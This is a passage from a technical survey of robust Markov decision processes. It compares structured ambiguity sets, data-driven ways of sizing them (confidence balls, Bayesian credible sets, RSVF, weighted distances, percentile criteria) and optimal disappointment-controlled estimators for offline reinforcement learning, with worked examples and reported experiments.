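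The choice therefore depends partly on whether the planner expects a fixed but unknown kernel or new disturbances at each step. Rectangularity is the right assumption for disturbances that can respond to the current state, but it can be far too pessimistic for a fixed kernel whose errors are linked across states and actions.

### Faster algorithms for s-rectangular sets

The s-rectangular model lets the actions in a state share one error budget, but this makes each Bellman update harder because the planner has to find the best randomisation over actions and the worst division of the budget together. Early methods solved this problem with a general-purpose optimisation solver for every state in every iteration, which was practical only for small problems.

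*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) considers sets in which the distances for the actions in a state sum to at most a budget κ. It reduces the update to a series of projection problems. Each projection finds the smallest change to one action's distribution that lowers the action's value to a target level β. The adversary can hold the planner to β if these changes, summed over the actions, fit within κ, so the algorithm searches for the lowest such β. In the example with actions A and B, lowering one action's value from 6 to β takes an L1 distance of (6 − β)/5. Lowering both takes twice that, and setting the total equal to the budget of 0.4 gives β = 5, the same value as the coin toss.

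Ho and colleagues solve the projections exactly for weighted 1-norm and 2-norm distances, and approximately for KL and the Burg entropy. In their tests on synthetic and standard benchmark problems, the algorithms were several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers. The robust problem often took only a logarithmic factor longer to solve than the ordinary one. An earlier method by Derman and colleagues (2021) is nearly as fast as ordinary planning, but Ho and colleagues note that its worst-case "probabilities" may be negative or not add up to 1, which can make the policy needlessly conservative.

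Computing time is thus no longer a strong reason to prefer (s,a)-rectangular sets, at least for these distances. Ho and colleagues add that the shared budget typically leads to better policies, for example when the set comes from data. This is plausible when the errors for different actions are independent, because they are then unlikely to all be large at once. If one cause affects every action in a state, a small shared budget leaves out the case that matters, where the errors are large for every action. An s-rectangular set also puts no shared limit on errors across states, so it still allows all ten states of the corridor to be bad at once.

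### Budgets on how many states deviate

A limit such as "at most two bad states" needs a different model, such as the "lightning does not strike twice" model. It starts from a nominal kernel and an s-rectangular set around it, and lets the transition probabilities depart from the nominal kernel at most k times along any one path. It suits a planner who expects a few isolated faults but doesn't know where they will occur.

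A planner can solve this model by adding a counter to the state. Write Vⱼ(s) for the value of state s when the adversary has j departures left. For j of at least 1,

Vⱼ(s) = max over a of min{ E[R + γVⱼ(s′)], min over p in U(s, a) of Eₚ[R + γVⱼ₋₁(s′)] }

where E is the average under the nominal kernel and Eₚ the average under p. The adversary either leaves the kernel alone and keeps its budget or spends one departure on the worst distribution it can find. When j reaches 0, only the nominal term remains. In the corridor, the chance of surviving the remaining states is the smaller of 0.95 times the chance with the budget intact and 0.85 times the chance with one departure fewer. With k = 2, this gives the 0.48 in the table. The counter multiplies the number of states by k + 1, which is a modest cost when k is small.

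The planner has to know the counter, but Grand-Clément stresses that a decision-maker normally sees only which states occur, not the probabilities that produced them. A robot that has just crossed a state safely cannot tell whether the chance of failure there was 0.05 or 0.15. This doesn't matter in a corridor without choices, but a robot that decides halfway whether to turn back would need information it does not have. The model also counts a separate departure at each time step. If the robot spends five steps in a permanently bad state, the adversary uses up five departures, so a budget meant for two bad states may not cover even one.

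The k-rectangular model, which Ho and colleagues attribute to Mannor and colleagues (2016), generalises the counter. It applies to problems with a fixed number of steps in which no state occurs twice. The planner learns the true rows for the states it has visited, and these restrict the possible rows for the remaining states. A set is k-rectangular if the remaining possibilities can take at most k different forms. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because the rows already learned do not restrict the others. The corridor with at most two bad states has k = 3, because the number of bad states still allowed can be two, one or zero. The planner adds the current form to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most k, and then uses the methods for (s,a)-rectangular sets.

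This covers many kinds of knowledge, but k can be very large. If a planner knows only that one of ten s-rectangular sets is correct, any non-empty subset of the ten could be consistent with the rows seen so far, which allows up to 1,023 forms. The planner also still has to observe the true transition probabilities along the way. Grand-Clément finds it unclear how to extend the model to problems without a final step.

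### Shared factors and factored models

Sometimes the planner knows that a few common mechanisms drive the transitions everywhere. An r-rectangular set describes each next-state distribution as a mixture of r factors:

P(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′)

Each factor wᵢ is a distribution over next states that the adversary picks from its own set Wᵢ, independently of the other factors. The weights uᵢ(s, a) are known and sum to 1. For example, a machine might undergo normal wear, after which its expected value is 10, or a shock, after which the value is between 0 and 5. If gentle use puts a weight of 0.1 on the shock and heavy use 0.4, gentle use is worth between 9 and 9.5 and heavy use between 6 and 8. The width of each range is proportional to the weight on the shock, a difference that a ball of one fixed radius would ignore.

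If the rewards depend only on the current state and action, a planner can solve these problems efficiently. Grand-Clément proves that, in this case, every memoryless policy also has the same worst-case return as it would under the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing the r-rectangular one. This is because the value of a next state doesn't depend on where the process came from. The version of a factor that does the most damage in one state therefore does the most damage in all of them, and the adversary gains nothing from choosing separately for each state. The factors reduce conservatism only by narrowing the set for each row, and linking the rows doesn't reduce it further. The same result holds if the weights are also uncertain, separately for each state and action. Grand-Clément suggests that it may be easier to work with rectangular sets directly.

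The result fails if the reward depends on the next state. Computing a policy's worst-case return is then NP-hard even with a single factor, and memory can help. In one of Grand-Clément's examples with two states and γ = 0.9, the best memoryless policy guarantees −3.33, while a policy that learns from the state it reaches after one step guarantees about −2.66. His results on budgets and factors are theorems without experiments, so they show which problems a planner can solve but not how much the extra structure would improve the return in an application.

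In a factored model, the state consists of several variables, such as the conditions of separate machines, and each variable has its own small transition table. Suppose two machines fail independently, each with a nominal probability of 0.05 that could be as high as 0.15. The chance that both fail is 0.0025 nominally and 0.0225 at worst. A total-variation ball over the joint outcomes would need a radius of 0.18 to include that worst case, but it would then also let the adversary raise the chance of a double failure to 0.1825, about eight times the factored worst case. Keeping the tables separate rules this out, but if the machines are not independent, for example because a power cut can stop both, the factored set is too small.

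The expected value is linear in each machine's failure probability when the others stay fixed, so the worst case always puts each probability at one end of its range. With two machines there are four combinations to check, but with twenty there are more than a million, unless the problem has further structure. States that share the same uncertain tables are also coupled. The planner can restore the Bellman equation by letting the adversary choose the tables separately for each state and action, but this makes the solution more conservative.

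### Coupled uncertainty in the rewards

Coupling is much easier to handle when the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain. A policy's expected return is then linear in the rewards, because it is the sum over all states and actions of the reward times the expected discounted number of visits. Changing a transition probability, by contrast, changes how often the process visits later states.

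Grand-Clément shows that a memoryless policy is optimal for any closed and bounded set of rewards, however the set links the states. Suppose each state of the corridor normally charges a toll of 5 but may charge 15, and the planner knows that at most two tolls are high. Without discounting, the crossing costs 50 if no toll is high, 150 if every toll is high, and at most 70 under the limit of two. If the planner had a choice of routes, it could find the best one under that limit with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. It would not need to know how many high tolls it had already paid. The best policy may still have to randomise, and it may depend on where the process starts.

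These results assume that the planner does not learn the true reward function from the rewards it receives. Suppose one of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the planner does not know which. With γ = 0.9, choosing at random with equal probability at every step gives an expected return of 5, while using the first reward to identify the better action gives 9.5. If the set also contains all mixtures of the two reward functions, the adversary can make both actions give 0.5, and observing the rewards no longer helps.

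When rewards and transitions are both uncertain, the Bellman equation depends on the pairs of expected reward and transition probabilities that can occur together. If these pairs form a closed, bounded, convex and s-rectangular set, the usual methods apply. But the set of pairs may not be convex even if the original set is. For example, if a shop's price and its chance of a sale both equal an unknown number λ between 0 and 1, the expected revenue is λ². A 0.5 chance of a sale therefore occurs only with an expected revenue of 0.25, but a convex set would also have to pair it with 0.5, the midpoint between the revenues at λ = 0 and λ = 1.

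## Sizing the set from the amount of data

When sampling error is the only concern, a planner can calculate the radius from the number of observations. The usual aim is a safe return estimate, which exceeds the policy's true return with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.1, the planner accepts a 10% risk of overestimating the return. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) considers planners who have a fixed dataset and cannot experiment, as often happens in medicine and agriculture. A low safe estimate is a reason for them to collect more data or keep the policy they already use.

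### The usual L1 radius

Suppose the data contain n transitions from some state after some action. Let p̂ be the observed frequencies of the next states and p their true probabilities. The L1 distance between p̂ and p is twice the largest overestimate p̂(Q) − p(Q) for any group Q of next states, because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out over all the states. For one fixed group, p̂(Q) is the average of n yes-or-no outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, gives

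Pr[p̂(Q) − p(Q) ≥ r/2] ≤ exp(−nr²/2)

With S states there are 2^S − 2 groups to check, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states. The chance that at least one group fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, which statisticians call the union bound. Therefore

Pr[L1 distance ≥ r] ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nr²/2)

The kernel has SA rows, one for each state and action, and the planner wants every row to lie inside its ball. A second union bound allows each row a failure probability of δ/(SA). Setting the right-hand side equal to δ/(SA), solving for r and rounding 2^S − 2 up to 2^S gives the usual radius:

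r = √((2/n) log(SA 2^S/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every true row is then in its ball, so the robust value of every policy is at most its true value from every starting state. This includes the policy the planner chooses.

Petrik and Russell illustrate their methods on a problem with three states and one action, using the same counts as the running example (3, 2 and 5). For δ = 0.1, the formula gives the following results if the counts grow in the same proportions.

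| Observations | L1 radius | Worst-case value of the risky action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 5.8 |

The safe action is worth 4.5, so the planner needs 122 observations before choosing the risky one.

### Where the slack comes from

This radius is much larger than it needs to be. The calculation allowed each row a failure probability of 1 in 30, but if the true probabilities are (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), the frequencies from ten trials have only about a 1 in 4,500 chance of landing more than 1.05 away from them.

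The union bound causes part of this gap, because it adds the probabilities of events that often happen together. A sample that overestimates the bad state will often also overestimate the bad and middling states combined. The problem gets worse with more states, since each extra state doubles the number of groups. With 100 states, 10 actions and δ = 0.1, the radius exceeds 2 until each row has 40 observations. No two distributions are further apart than 2, so up to that point the ball contains every distribution and the data have no effect. Reducing the radius to 0.1 takes about 15,700 observations per row, or nearly 16 million in total. Petrik and Russell note that the total must grow roughly with the square of the number of states.

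Knowing the order of the states' values greatly reduces the amount of data needed. The adversary always moves probability from the best states to the worst, so only groups such as "the best five states" matter, and there are about S of these instead of 2^S. Petrik and Russell show that S can then replace 2^S in the formula, which reduces the observations needed in the 100-state problem from 15,700 to about 2,800. They present the smaller set mainly as a way to study the limits of such bounds, since planners often do not know the order in advance.

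The confidence ball's guarantee also holds for every possible value function at once, although the planner uses only one. If the planner had known the values 0, 5 and 10 before seeing any data, Hoeffding's inequality could bound the average value directly, without considering groups of states. The lower bound would then be about 1.9 instead of 0.9 at the same failure probability. In most problems, the planner can't use this bound because it computes the value function from the same data. The guarantee also covers every policy, including those the planner will never use.

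A sharper inequality does not necessarily raise the guaranteed return. Petrik and Russell suggested Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik later tested it in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019), on four problems with 100 observations per state and action. Unweighted L1 sets based on Bernstein's inequality never gave a higher guaranteed return than those based on Hoeffding's.

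### Credible sets and the role of the prior

Petrik and Russell's first alternative is Bayesian. The planner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over kernels that expresses what is plausible before the data arrive, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The planner then draws many kernels from the posterior and takes their average as the centre of the set. For each state and action, the planner measures the L1 distance from the centre to each draw and picks the smallest radius that leaves out less than a fraction δ/(SA) of the draws, which gives a ball called a credible set.

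In the running example, a uniform prior treats all distributions over the three outcomes as equally plausible. After ten observations, the posterior mean is about (0.31, 0.23, 0.46) and the radius is about 0.62. The worst-case value is about 2.7, three times the value of 0.9 that the confidence ball gives.

For any true kernel, the confidence ball gives too high an estimate on at most a fraction δ of the datasets that kernel could generate. The credible set instead takes the dataset as fixed and limits the posterior probability that the estimate is too high to δ. That probability is only as reliable as the prior. If the prior carried as much weight as 30 observations, 28 of them good, the credible estimate would still be above 7 after the ten real observations, although the action is worth 6 if the observed frequencies are correct.

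A uniform prior is not neutral either, because it depends on the list of possible outcomes. If the planner adds the disaster worth −100 to the list, the posterior mean gives it a probability of 1/14 even though it never occurred in the data. The mean value of the action then falls from about 5.8 to −1.8 before the adversary changes any probabilities. If the planner leaves the disaster off the list, its probability stays at zero no matter how large the radius is. Petrik and Russell similarly treated any transition missing from the data as impossible when they built the confidence sets in their experiments. This makes the sets much smaller when most transitions are impossible, but the formal guarantee no longer applies if a missing transition can occur.

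A credible set can also shrink while the policy is in use. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) applies this to a surveillance mission whose planner has a list of possible threat types for each location. At the start, the ambiguity set contains every transition model consistent with the list. As observations rule out threat types, the set shrinks and the policy becomes less cautious.

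### Fitting the set to the value function

Given the data, the value function that the planner computes is a fixed object, even though the true kernel remains uncertain. A Bayesian planner therefore only has to protect that one function. The difficulty is that the value function depends on the ambiguity set, which in turn depends on the value function. Petrik and Russell's algorithm RSVF, short for "robustification with sensible value functions", handles this by trial and error:

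1. Start with some value function, such as the optimal one for the posterior mean, and put it on a list.
2. For each state and action, and each value function v on the list, compute the expected next value Σ p(s′)v(s′) under every posterior draw. Find the number g that all but a fraction δ/(SA) of the draws reach or exceed.
3. For each state and action, find the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every v on the list, at least one distribution with an expected next value of g or less. A linear program gives both the centre and the radius.
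4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls to get a new policy and value function.
5. Check whether the balls also satisfy the condition in step 3 for the new value function. If they do, stop and report the robust value. Otherwise, add the new value function to the list and go back to step 2.

The resulting balls need not contain the true kernel. In the running example, if the only value function on the list is the one with values 0, 5 and 10, g is about 3.6. A "ball" consisting of the single distribution (0.54, 0.20, 0.26) is enough, because its expected value is 3.6. This distribution is almost certainly not the true one, but it gives a safe estimate for these values, well above the credible set's 2.7. With several value functions on the list, the ball has to grow, because a distribution that is pessimistic for one function may be optimistic for another.

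The loop is not guaranteed to end, but if it does, the reported value is safe with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Petrik and Russel suggest limiting the number of rounds and then using credible sets for any states and actions that still fail the check. An earlier version of their work, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), proposes another stopping rule. The value functions never increase from one round to the next, so the planner can stop once they fall below those from the credible sets.

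Petrik and Russell first tested the methods on a single update, in which one action leads to five states worth 1 to 5. They drew the true probabilities from a uniform prior, simulated 200 datasets of each size, and asked for 95% confidence. An ideal method would therefore overestimate the return in 5% of cases. The confidence and credible sets never overestimated it, while RSVF did about 5% of the time. Of the robust methods, RSVF also gave the tightest estimates. The posterior mean alone came closer to the true return on average but offered no meaningful protection against overestimates.

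In an inventory version of the test, demand was normally distributed, and the planner knew its standard deviation and had a normal prior on its mean. With this prior knowledge, credible sets were much tighter than confidence sets, and RSVF was tighter still, with almost the same rates of overestimation as before. But in both versions the true model came from the prior that the Bayesian methods used, so the 5% result shows how RSVF performs when the prior is right.

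RSVF was less well calibrated on full MDPs. In RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which a swimmer tries to reach the far end of a river, credible sets with an uninformative prior were only slightly better than confidence sets. RSVF was clearly better than both, but none of the three methods overestimated the return in any of the 100 repetitions. The overestimation rate was also 0% in a model of a growing animal population. Russel and Petrik found that RSVF's estimates there were tighter than those from credible sets by almost a factor of two. They attribute the remaining conservatism to the union bound across states, the approximate construction of the balls, and rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the worst case for every row at once.

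### Weighted distances

A less drastic way to use the value function is to keep the ball but change its shape. Russel and colleagues give each next state i a weight wᵢ and measure distance as Σ wᵢ|pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|. A large weight makes it expensive for the adversary to change the probability of that state. If zᵢ is the value of state i and λ is halfway between the highest and lowest values, their recommended weight is

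wᵢ = |zᵢ − λ| / √(Σⱼ (zⱼ − λ)²)

The very good and very bad states get the largest weights. In the running example λ is 5, so the good and bad states get equal weights and the middling state gets essentially zero. The formula maximises a lower bound on the worst-case value for a fixed radius, because the exact problem is too hard to solve.

The planner then has to recompute the radius. With a posterior, the planner only has to replace the ordinary distances with weighted ones before sorting the draws. For confidence sets, Russel and colleagues prove new versions of the union bound, which the planner can solve numerically for the radius. They assume that a rough estimate of the value function is available for choosing the weights. Their confidence bounds hold for fixed weights, so a planner who estimates the weights from the same data needs a further argument to keep the guarantee.

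The experiments used 100 observations per state and action. The table gives the guaranteed returns at 95% confidence for L1 sets, with confidence sets based on Hoeffding's inequality. Cart-pole is the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

| Problem | Credible set, unweighted | Credible set, weighted | Confidence set, unweighted | Confidence set, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RiverSwim | 2,278 | 21,591 | 490 | 655 |
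| Population control | −107,348 | −7,552 | −110,656 | −89,607 |
| Inventory | 295 | 419 | 184 | 233 |
| Cart-pole | 23.9 | 26.4 | 3.5 | 24.7 |

Weighting increased the guarantee in every row, and made it more than nine times as large for credible sets in RiverSwim. The guarantee is a lower bound on the return, so increasing it doesn't show that the policy's actual return is higher. Russel and colleagues also tried the L∞ distance, which limits the largest change in any one probability. It can do better than L1 when all but a few states have the same value, as in their example with the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and −5.

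### The percentile criterion

If the aim is a high return with probability 1 − δ, the planner could also try to maximise that return directly. The percentile criterion asks for the policy with the largest number y such that the posterior probability of a return of at least y is 1 − δ or more. Solving this exactly is NP-hard. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose an approximation that does not construct an ambiguity set explicitly. They replace the minimum in the robust Bellman equation with a low percentile:

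V(s) = max over a of the α-percentile of Σ p(s′)[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here p is drawn from the posterior, and the α-percentile is the level that the sum reaches or exceeds with probability 1 − α. To compute it, the planner evaluates the sum for each posterior draw, sorts the results, and takes the one at the α-percentile. Repeated substitution converges at the rate γ, so this method, unlike RSVF, is guaranteed to stop. Setting α = δ/S gives a lower bound on the policy's value in all states at once, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

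Lobo and colleagues illustrate the difference with an action that has two good outcomes, each worth 0.25, and a bad one worth −1. The posterior mean probability of the bad outcome is about 0.04, and the planner accepts a risk of δ = 0.2. An L1 credible set has a radius of 0.277, which lets the adversary raise the probability of the bad outcome to 0.18 and lowers the guaranteed value to 0.025. But the posterior gives only about a 2% chance that the bad outcome is that likely. Taking the percentile of the value directly gives a guaranteed value of 0.17 by their calculation, or about 0.15 by an exact calculation.

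The gap grows with the number of states. A credible set must contain most of the posterior in all directions at once, whereas the percentile depends only on the direction in which the value changes. Lobo and colleagues prove that with plenty of data, any credible set extends further than the set implied by the percentile method in at least one direction, by a factor that grows with √S. At α = 0.05, this factor is about 1.9 for 5 states and about 5 for 50 states.

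Lobo and colleagues tested the policies by drawing models from a posterior, training policies on some of them and computing the 5th percentile of each policy's return across the others. In the inventory problem, the percentile method scored 458, compared with 454 for a weighted L1 credible set, 370 for an unweighted one and zero for a Hoeffding set. On the smaller of two population problems, it scored −3,102 and the weighted credible set scored −5,290. In RiverSwim, it scored 68.5 and the weighted set 67.9, a difference well within the margin of error. Weighting therefore provided most of the gain in two of these three problems.

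A "soft-robust" method that gives more importance to the average return scored slightly higher on inventory, at 461. It also did better than the percentile method on RiverSwim and the larger population problem when δ was 0.3, but it has no probabilistic guarantee. Lobo and colleagues say their main limitation is that the percentile method ignores correlations between errors in different states and actions.

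### Which distances allow a shrinking radius

L1 is convenient for such calculations, but a planner may have good reason to prefer another distance. In *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, Ramani (2026) derives the conditions a distance must satisfy for data-based radii to work. In this model, the next state depends on the current state, the action and a random disturbance, such as daily demand in the stock-control problem. The planner has N independent observations of the disturbance and puts a ball around their empirical distribution. Each observation is informative about all states and actions, so the planner needs no union bound over the rows of a kernel.

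The first condition is that whenever the chosen distance between two sequences of distributions goes to zero, the difference between a function's averages under them also goes to zero, uniformly over all functions of limited size and slope. Total variation, KL, chi-square and Wasserstein distances all satisfy this. With this condition met, if the radius shrinks to zero as N grows, the robust value and the true value of the robust policy both converge to the best achievable value with probability one. The proof also requires bounded costs and some continuity in the model.

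Ramani adds a second condition to provide a guarantee for a finite number of observations, which convergence alone does not give. For each sample size N and each δ, there must be a radius, smaller than the largest possible distance, at which the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. Because Ramani works with costs, the robust value is then an upper bound on the policy's true cost, also with probability at least 1 − δ.

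How fast this radius can shrink depends on the distance. Under the Wasserstein distance, it falls as N^(−1/2) if the disturbance is a single number, but only as N^(−1/m) if the disturbance has m ≥ 3 components. Halving the radius therefore takes 4 times as much data for one product's demand and about 1,000 times as much for the joint demand for ten products. The formula's constants also depend on the tails of the unknown distribution, so the planner needs outside knowledge about extreme values to compute the radius.

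For total variation, there is an explicit formula for the radius when the number of possible disturbances is finite. For KL and chi-square, Ramani gives only an approximate version of the second condition. An exact version cannot hold in general when the ball is centred on the observed frequencies, because under either divergence the true distribution is infinitely far from the centre whenever a possible outcome is absent from the data.

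Under stronger smoothness assumptions, Ramani also bounds how far the robust policy is from optimal. The radius has to be large enough to cover the true distribution, but the bound rises with the radius, so the radius also has to be small enough to keep the loss within the planner's target. With enough data, a radius can meet both requirements. The bound is worst-case and includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which reaches 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so a planner is unlikely to use it to decide how much data to collect.

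Ramani contrasts these guarantees with planning on the observed frequencies alone. In his counterexample, a fair coin determines the costs of two actions:

| Action | Cost if tails | Cost if heads | True expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Second | 8 | 4 | 6 |

A planner who has seen a fraction h of heads estimates the costs as 12 − 10h and 8 − 4h and chooses the action with the lower estimate. With enough data, this is almost always the second action, the correct one. But whenever h is above one half, the estimated cost of the chosen action is too low. With an odd number of tosses, this happens exactly half the time. With an even number, the probability that the estimate is at least the true cost is highest for two tosses, at 0.75, and falls towards one half as the number grows. More data make the error smaller but do not make the estimate a reliable upper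 bound on the true cost.

A total-variation ball fixes this. After 100 tosses, a ball of radius about 0.12 contains the coin's true distribution with at least 90% probability, and it adds only about 0.5 to the estimated cost of the second action.

The ball need not be centred on the observed frequencies. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), which deals with single decisions rather than MDPs, points out that the argument only requires the ball to contain the true distribution with the stated probability. The centre could come from a predictive model, and the radius could depend on features such as recent volatility. In the paper's experiments, learned sets achieved reliable coverage in controlled settings, but neither their radii nor the resulting decisions were consistently better.

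### What the planner still has to supply

All of these methods take δ as an input. In the L1 formula, δ appears inside a logarithm, so the radius grows fairly slowly as δ falls. With 1,000 observations, moving from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.001 increases the radius from 0.10 to 0.14 and lowers the worst-case value from 5.5 to 5.3. The formula shows how reducing the risk changes the radius, but it cannot determine which risk is acceptable. A hospital and a warehouse with identical data could reasonably choose different values of δ, even if both used the least conservative estimator for their chosen value.

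Credible sets, RSVF and the percentile method also need a prior. With thousands of observations per state and action, the choice of prior usually matters little, as long as it does not rule out the true model. The prior has the most influence when data are scarce, which is also when these Bayesian methods offer the largest gains. A planner without a defensible prior can use the confidence ball and accept a lower guarantee.

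Finally, the observations must come from the environment where the policy will operate. Petrik and Russell allow any policy to have collected the data, but they assume each next state was drawn from the true kernel. With a million observations from the old environment, the L1 radius in the running example is about 0.003, far too small to cover the deployment shift of 0.4 in the earlier example. Ramani's bound for a changed distribution adds a term for the difference between the two environments, and collecting more of the old data does not shrink this term.

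## The least conservative set for a given risk of overestimating the return

All the methods for sizing a set start with a way of estimating the return from data, then work out the risk that it overestimates. Another line of research sets a limit on that risk first, then searches all possible ways of estimating the return for the least conservative one within the limit. The best estimate turns out to be the worst case over one particular ambiguity set, even though the search does not assume a worst case.

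### The optimizer's curse and disappointment

The optimizer's curse gets worse as the number of actions grows. In the earlier example, where every action is worth 5 and each estimate is 4 or 6, a single estimate is too high half the time. The higher of two estimates is too high 75% of the time, and the highest of ten is too high 99.9% of the time. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) notes that the same problem is called overfitting in machine learning and "error maximization" in finance.

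*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) points out that, for any fixed amount of data, the highest of several unbiased estimates of the return is too high on average. The only way to reduce this bias is to make the individual estimates too low.

The out-of-sample disappointment of a return estimate is the probability that it exceeds the true return. An estimate is safe if its disappointment is at most a stated δ. As in the earlier coin-toss example, more data do not make the plain average safe. Van Parys and colleagues show that its disappointment stays near one half even when there is only one action.

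The sensible aim is the highest estimate of the return that keeps disappointment under control. Minimizing disappointment alone is a poor target, because a planner can eliminate it by subtracting a huge number from every estimate.

### The best estimate from independent data

Suppose that a planner has T independent observations of the next state after some action, with observed frequencies p̂, and that the value v of each next state is known. An estimator can be any continuous function of p̂. Van Parys and colleagues require its disappointment to shrink at least as fast as exp(−rT) as T grows, whatever the true distribution is. They prove that one estimator satisfying this requirement is at least as high as all the others for every possible p̂. (They work with costs, so their signs are reversed.) It is

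min over p of Σ p(s′)v(s′), subject to Σ p̂(s′) log(p̂(s′)/p(s′)) ≤ r

This is the worst case over a ball in the Burg entropy, which is the KL divergence with its arguments in the less common order. The ball's radius is the required decay rate r.

The proof relies on Sanov's theorem from large deviations theory, the study of how quickly the probabilities of rare events vanish. If the true distribution is p, the probability of observing frequencies close to q is roughly exp(−T·D(q‖p)), where D(q‖p) = Σ q(s′) log(q(s′)/p(s′)).

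The estimator meets the requirement because it can overestimate the return only if the true distribution lies outside the ball. The observed frequencies are then more than r away from the true distribution, which happens with probability at most roughly exp(−rT).

No other estimator can meet the requirement and give a higher estimate than this one. Suppose one did give a higher estimate for some frequencies q. Then there is a distribution p, less than r away from q, under which the true return is below that estimate. If p is the true distribution, the probability of observing frequencies close to q shrinks more slowly than exp(−rT). The other estimator overestimates the return whenever such frequencies occur, so it violates the requirement.

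In terms of likelihood, the ball contains exactly those distributions under which the observed data are at least exp(−rT) times as probable as under the best-fitting distribution. For example, the engineer watched a machine run for 100 periods without a breakdown, which has probability (1 − x)¹⁰⁰ if the machine's breakdown probability is x. At r = 0.03, the ball contains every x for which that probability is at least exp(−3), or about 5%. So x can be as high as 0.03, which lowers the machine's estimated value from 100 to about 25.

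An ordinary KL ball excludes outcomes missing from the data, so it would leave the estimate at 100. This is why Van Parys and colleagues object to the usual order of the arguments in the KL divergence.

For small r, the estimate is below the nominal value by about √(2r × variance), where the variance is of v under the observed frequencies. In the running example the variance is 19, so r = 0.05 should lower the estimate by about 1.38. The exact reduction is 1.41, which takes the value of the risky action from 6 to 4.59. Quadrupling r only doubles the reduction, as long as r stays small.

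Like the guarantee of a confidence ball, this one covers all possible decisions at once, so it survives the optimizer's curse.

### One trajectory and a different policy

Reinforcement learning data are rarely independent, because each state depends on the one before. Sutter and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization*, extended the argument to other data-generating processes and found that the structure of the process determines the shape of the best set. Li and colleagues worked out what this means for an MDP when the planner has a single trajectory of T state-action pairs, produced by a behaviour policy that the planner may not know. The planner wants to estimate a different policy's long-run average reward per step, rather than its discounted return.

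For every state s, action a and next state s′, the planner computes ξ̂(s, a, s′), the fraction of steps in which the process was in s, took a and moved to s′. Li and colleagues add one fictitious transition from the end of the trajectory back to its start, so that the process enters each state as often as it leaves. These frequencies form the empirical state-action-next-state distribution. If every state-action pair occurs in the data, they determine an estimated kernel P̂ and an estimated behaviour policy π̂. The kernel estimate P̂(s, a, s′) is ξ̂(s, a, s′) divided by μ̂(s, a), the fraction of steps in which the process was in s and took a.

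Next comes the counterpart of Sanov's theorem. If the true kernel is P and the true behaviour policy is π₀, the probability of seeing frequencies close to ξ̂ is roughly exp(−T × rate), where

rate = Σ μ̂(s, a) log(π̂(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) + Σ μ̂(s, a) D(P̂(s, a)‖P(s, a))

The formula, known as the conditional relative entropy, contains two sums over all states and actions. The first measures how unusual the observed actions are, and the second measures how unusual the observed transitions are.

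The ambiguity set contains every model whose rate is at most a chosen radius ρ. An adversary gains nothing by changing the behaviour policy, which has no effect on the return of the policy under evaluation, so it spends the whole budget on the kernel:

Σ μ̂(s, a) D(P̂(s, a)‖P(s, a)) ≤ ρ

All the rows of the kernel share this budget, and distorting a row uses more of it if the data contain more observations of that row. Suppose two actions both have the observed frequencies (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) from the running example, and the behaviour policy took one of them in 90% of steps and the other in 10%. With ρ = 0.01 and fixed values for the next states, the adversary can lower the value of the common action from 6 to about 5.3 or that of the rare one from 6 to about 4.0, but not both.

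The last step corrects for the change of policy. For each kernel in the set, the planner computes how often the *evaluated* policy would visit each state in the long run, and the resulting average reward. The estimate is the lowest such average over the set. The set allows larger changes to the transition probabilities of actions that the behaviour policy rarely took. If the evaluated policy takes such an action often, those changes also matter more to the average reward, so the estimate is especially conservative about that action. Li and colleagues call this correction a "distribution shift", but it is not a deployment shift, because the environment's kernel stays the same throughout.

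They then prove the counterpart of the earlier theorem. If an estimator depends on the data through ξ̂, satisfies a mild continuity condition, and has a disappointment that decays at rate ρ or faster under every model, then for every ξ̂, its estimate is no higher than the worst case over this ball. The result extends to choosing a policy, if the planner considers only policies that give every action at least some small fixed probability. The planner picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward, and no other method with the same decay rate can give a higher estimate of its chosen policy's reward.

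This determines more of the set than the earlier methods do. The distance is the conditional relative entropy, the centre is the observed frequencies, and the rows share a single budget, with each row weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

### Two experiments

Li and colleagues tested the estimator on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent got a reward of 0 in the top-left cell, −5 in the bottom-right cell and −1.5 everywhere else. It moved in the intended direction with probability 0.7. The behaviour policy chose one direction about 90% of the time and another about 0.09% of the time, while the evaluated policy chose all four directions equally often. The data were 20 trajectories each of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

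Li and colleagues compared their robust estimator with an importance sampling estimator, which reweights the observed rewards to account for the change of policy, and with a robust estimator that uses an optimal transport set, similar to a Wasserstein ball. They varied the radius of both robust estimators and added various offsets to the importance sampling estimate. For any given limit on the measured disappointment, their estimator gave the highest predicted reward. Unlike the other two, it did not require knowledge of the behaviour policy.

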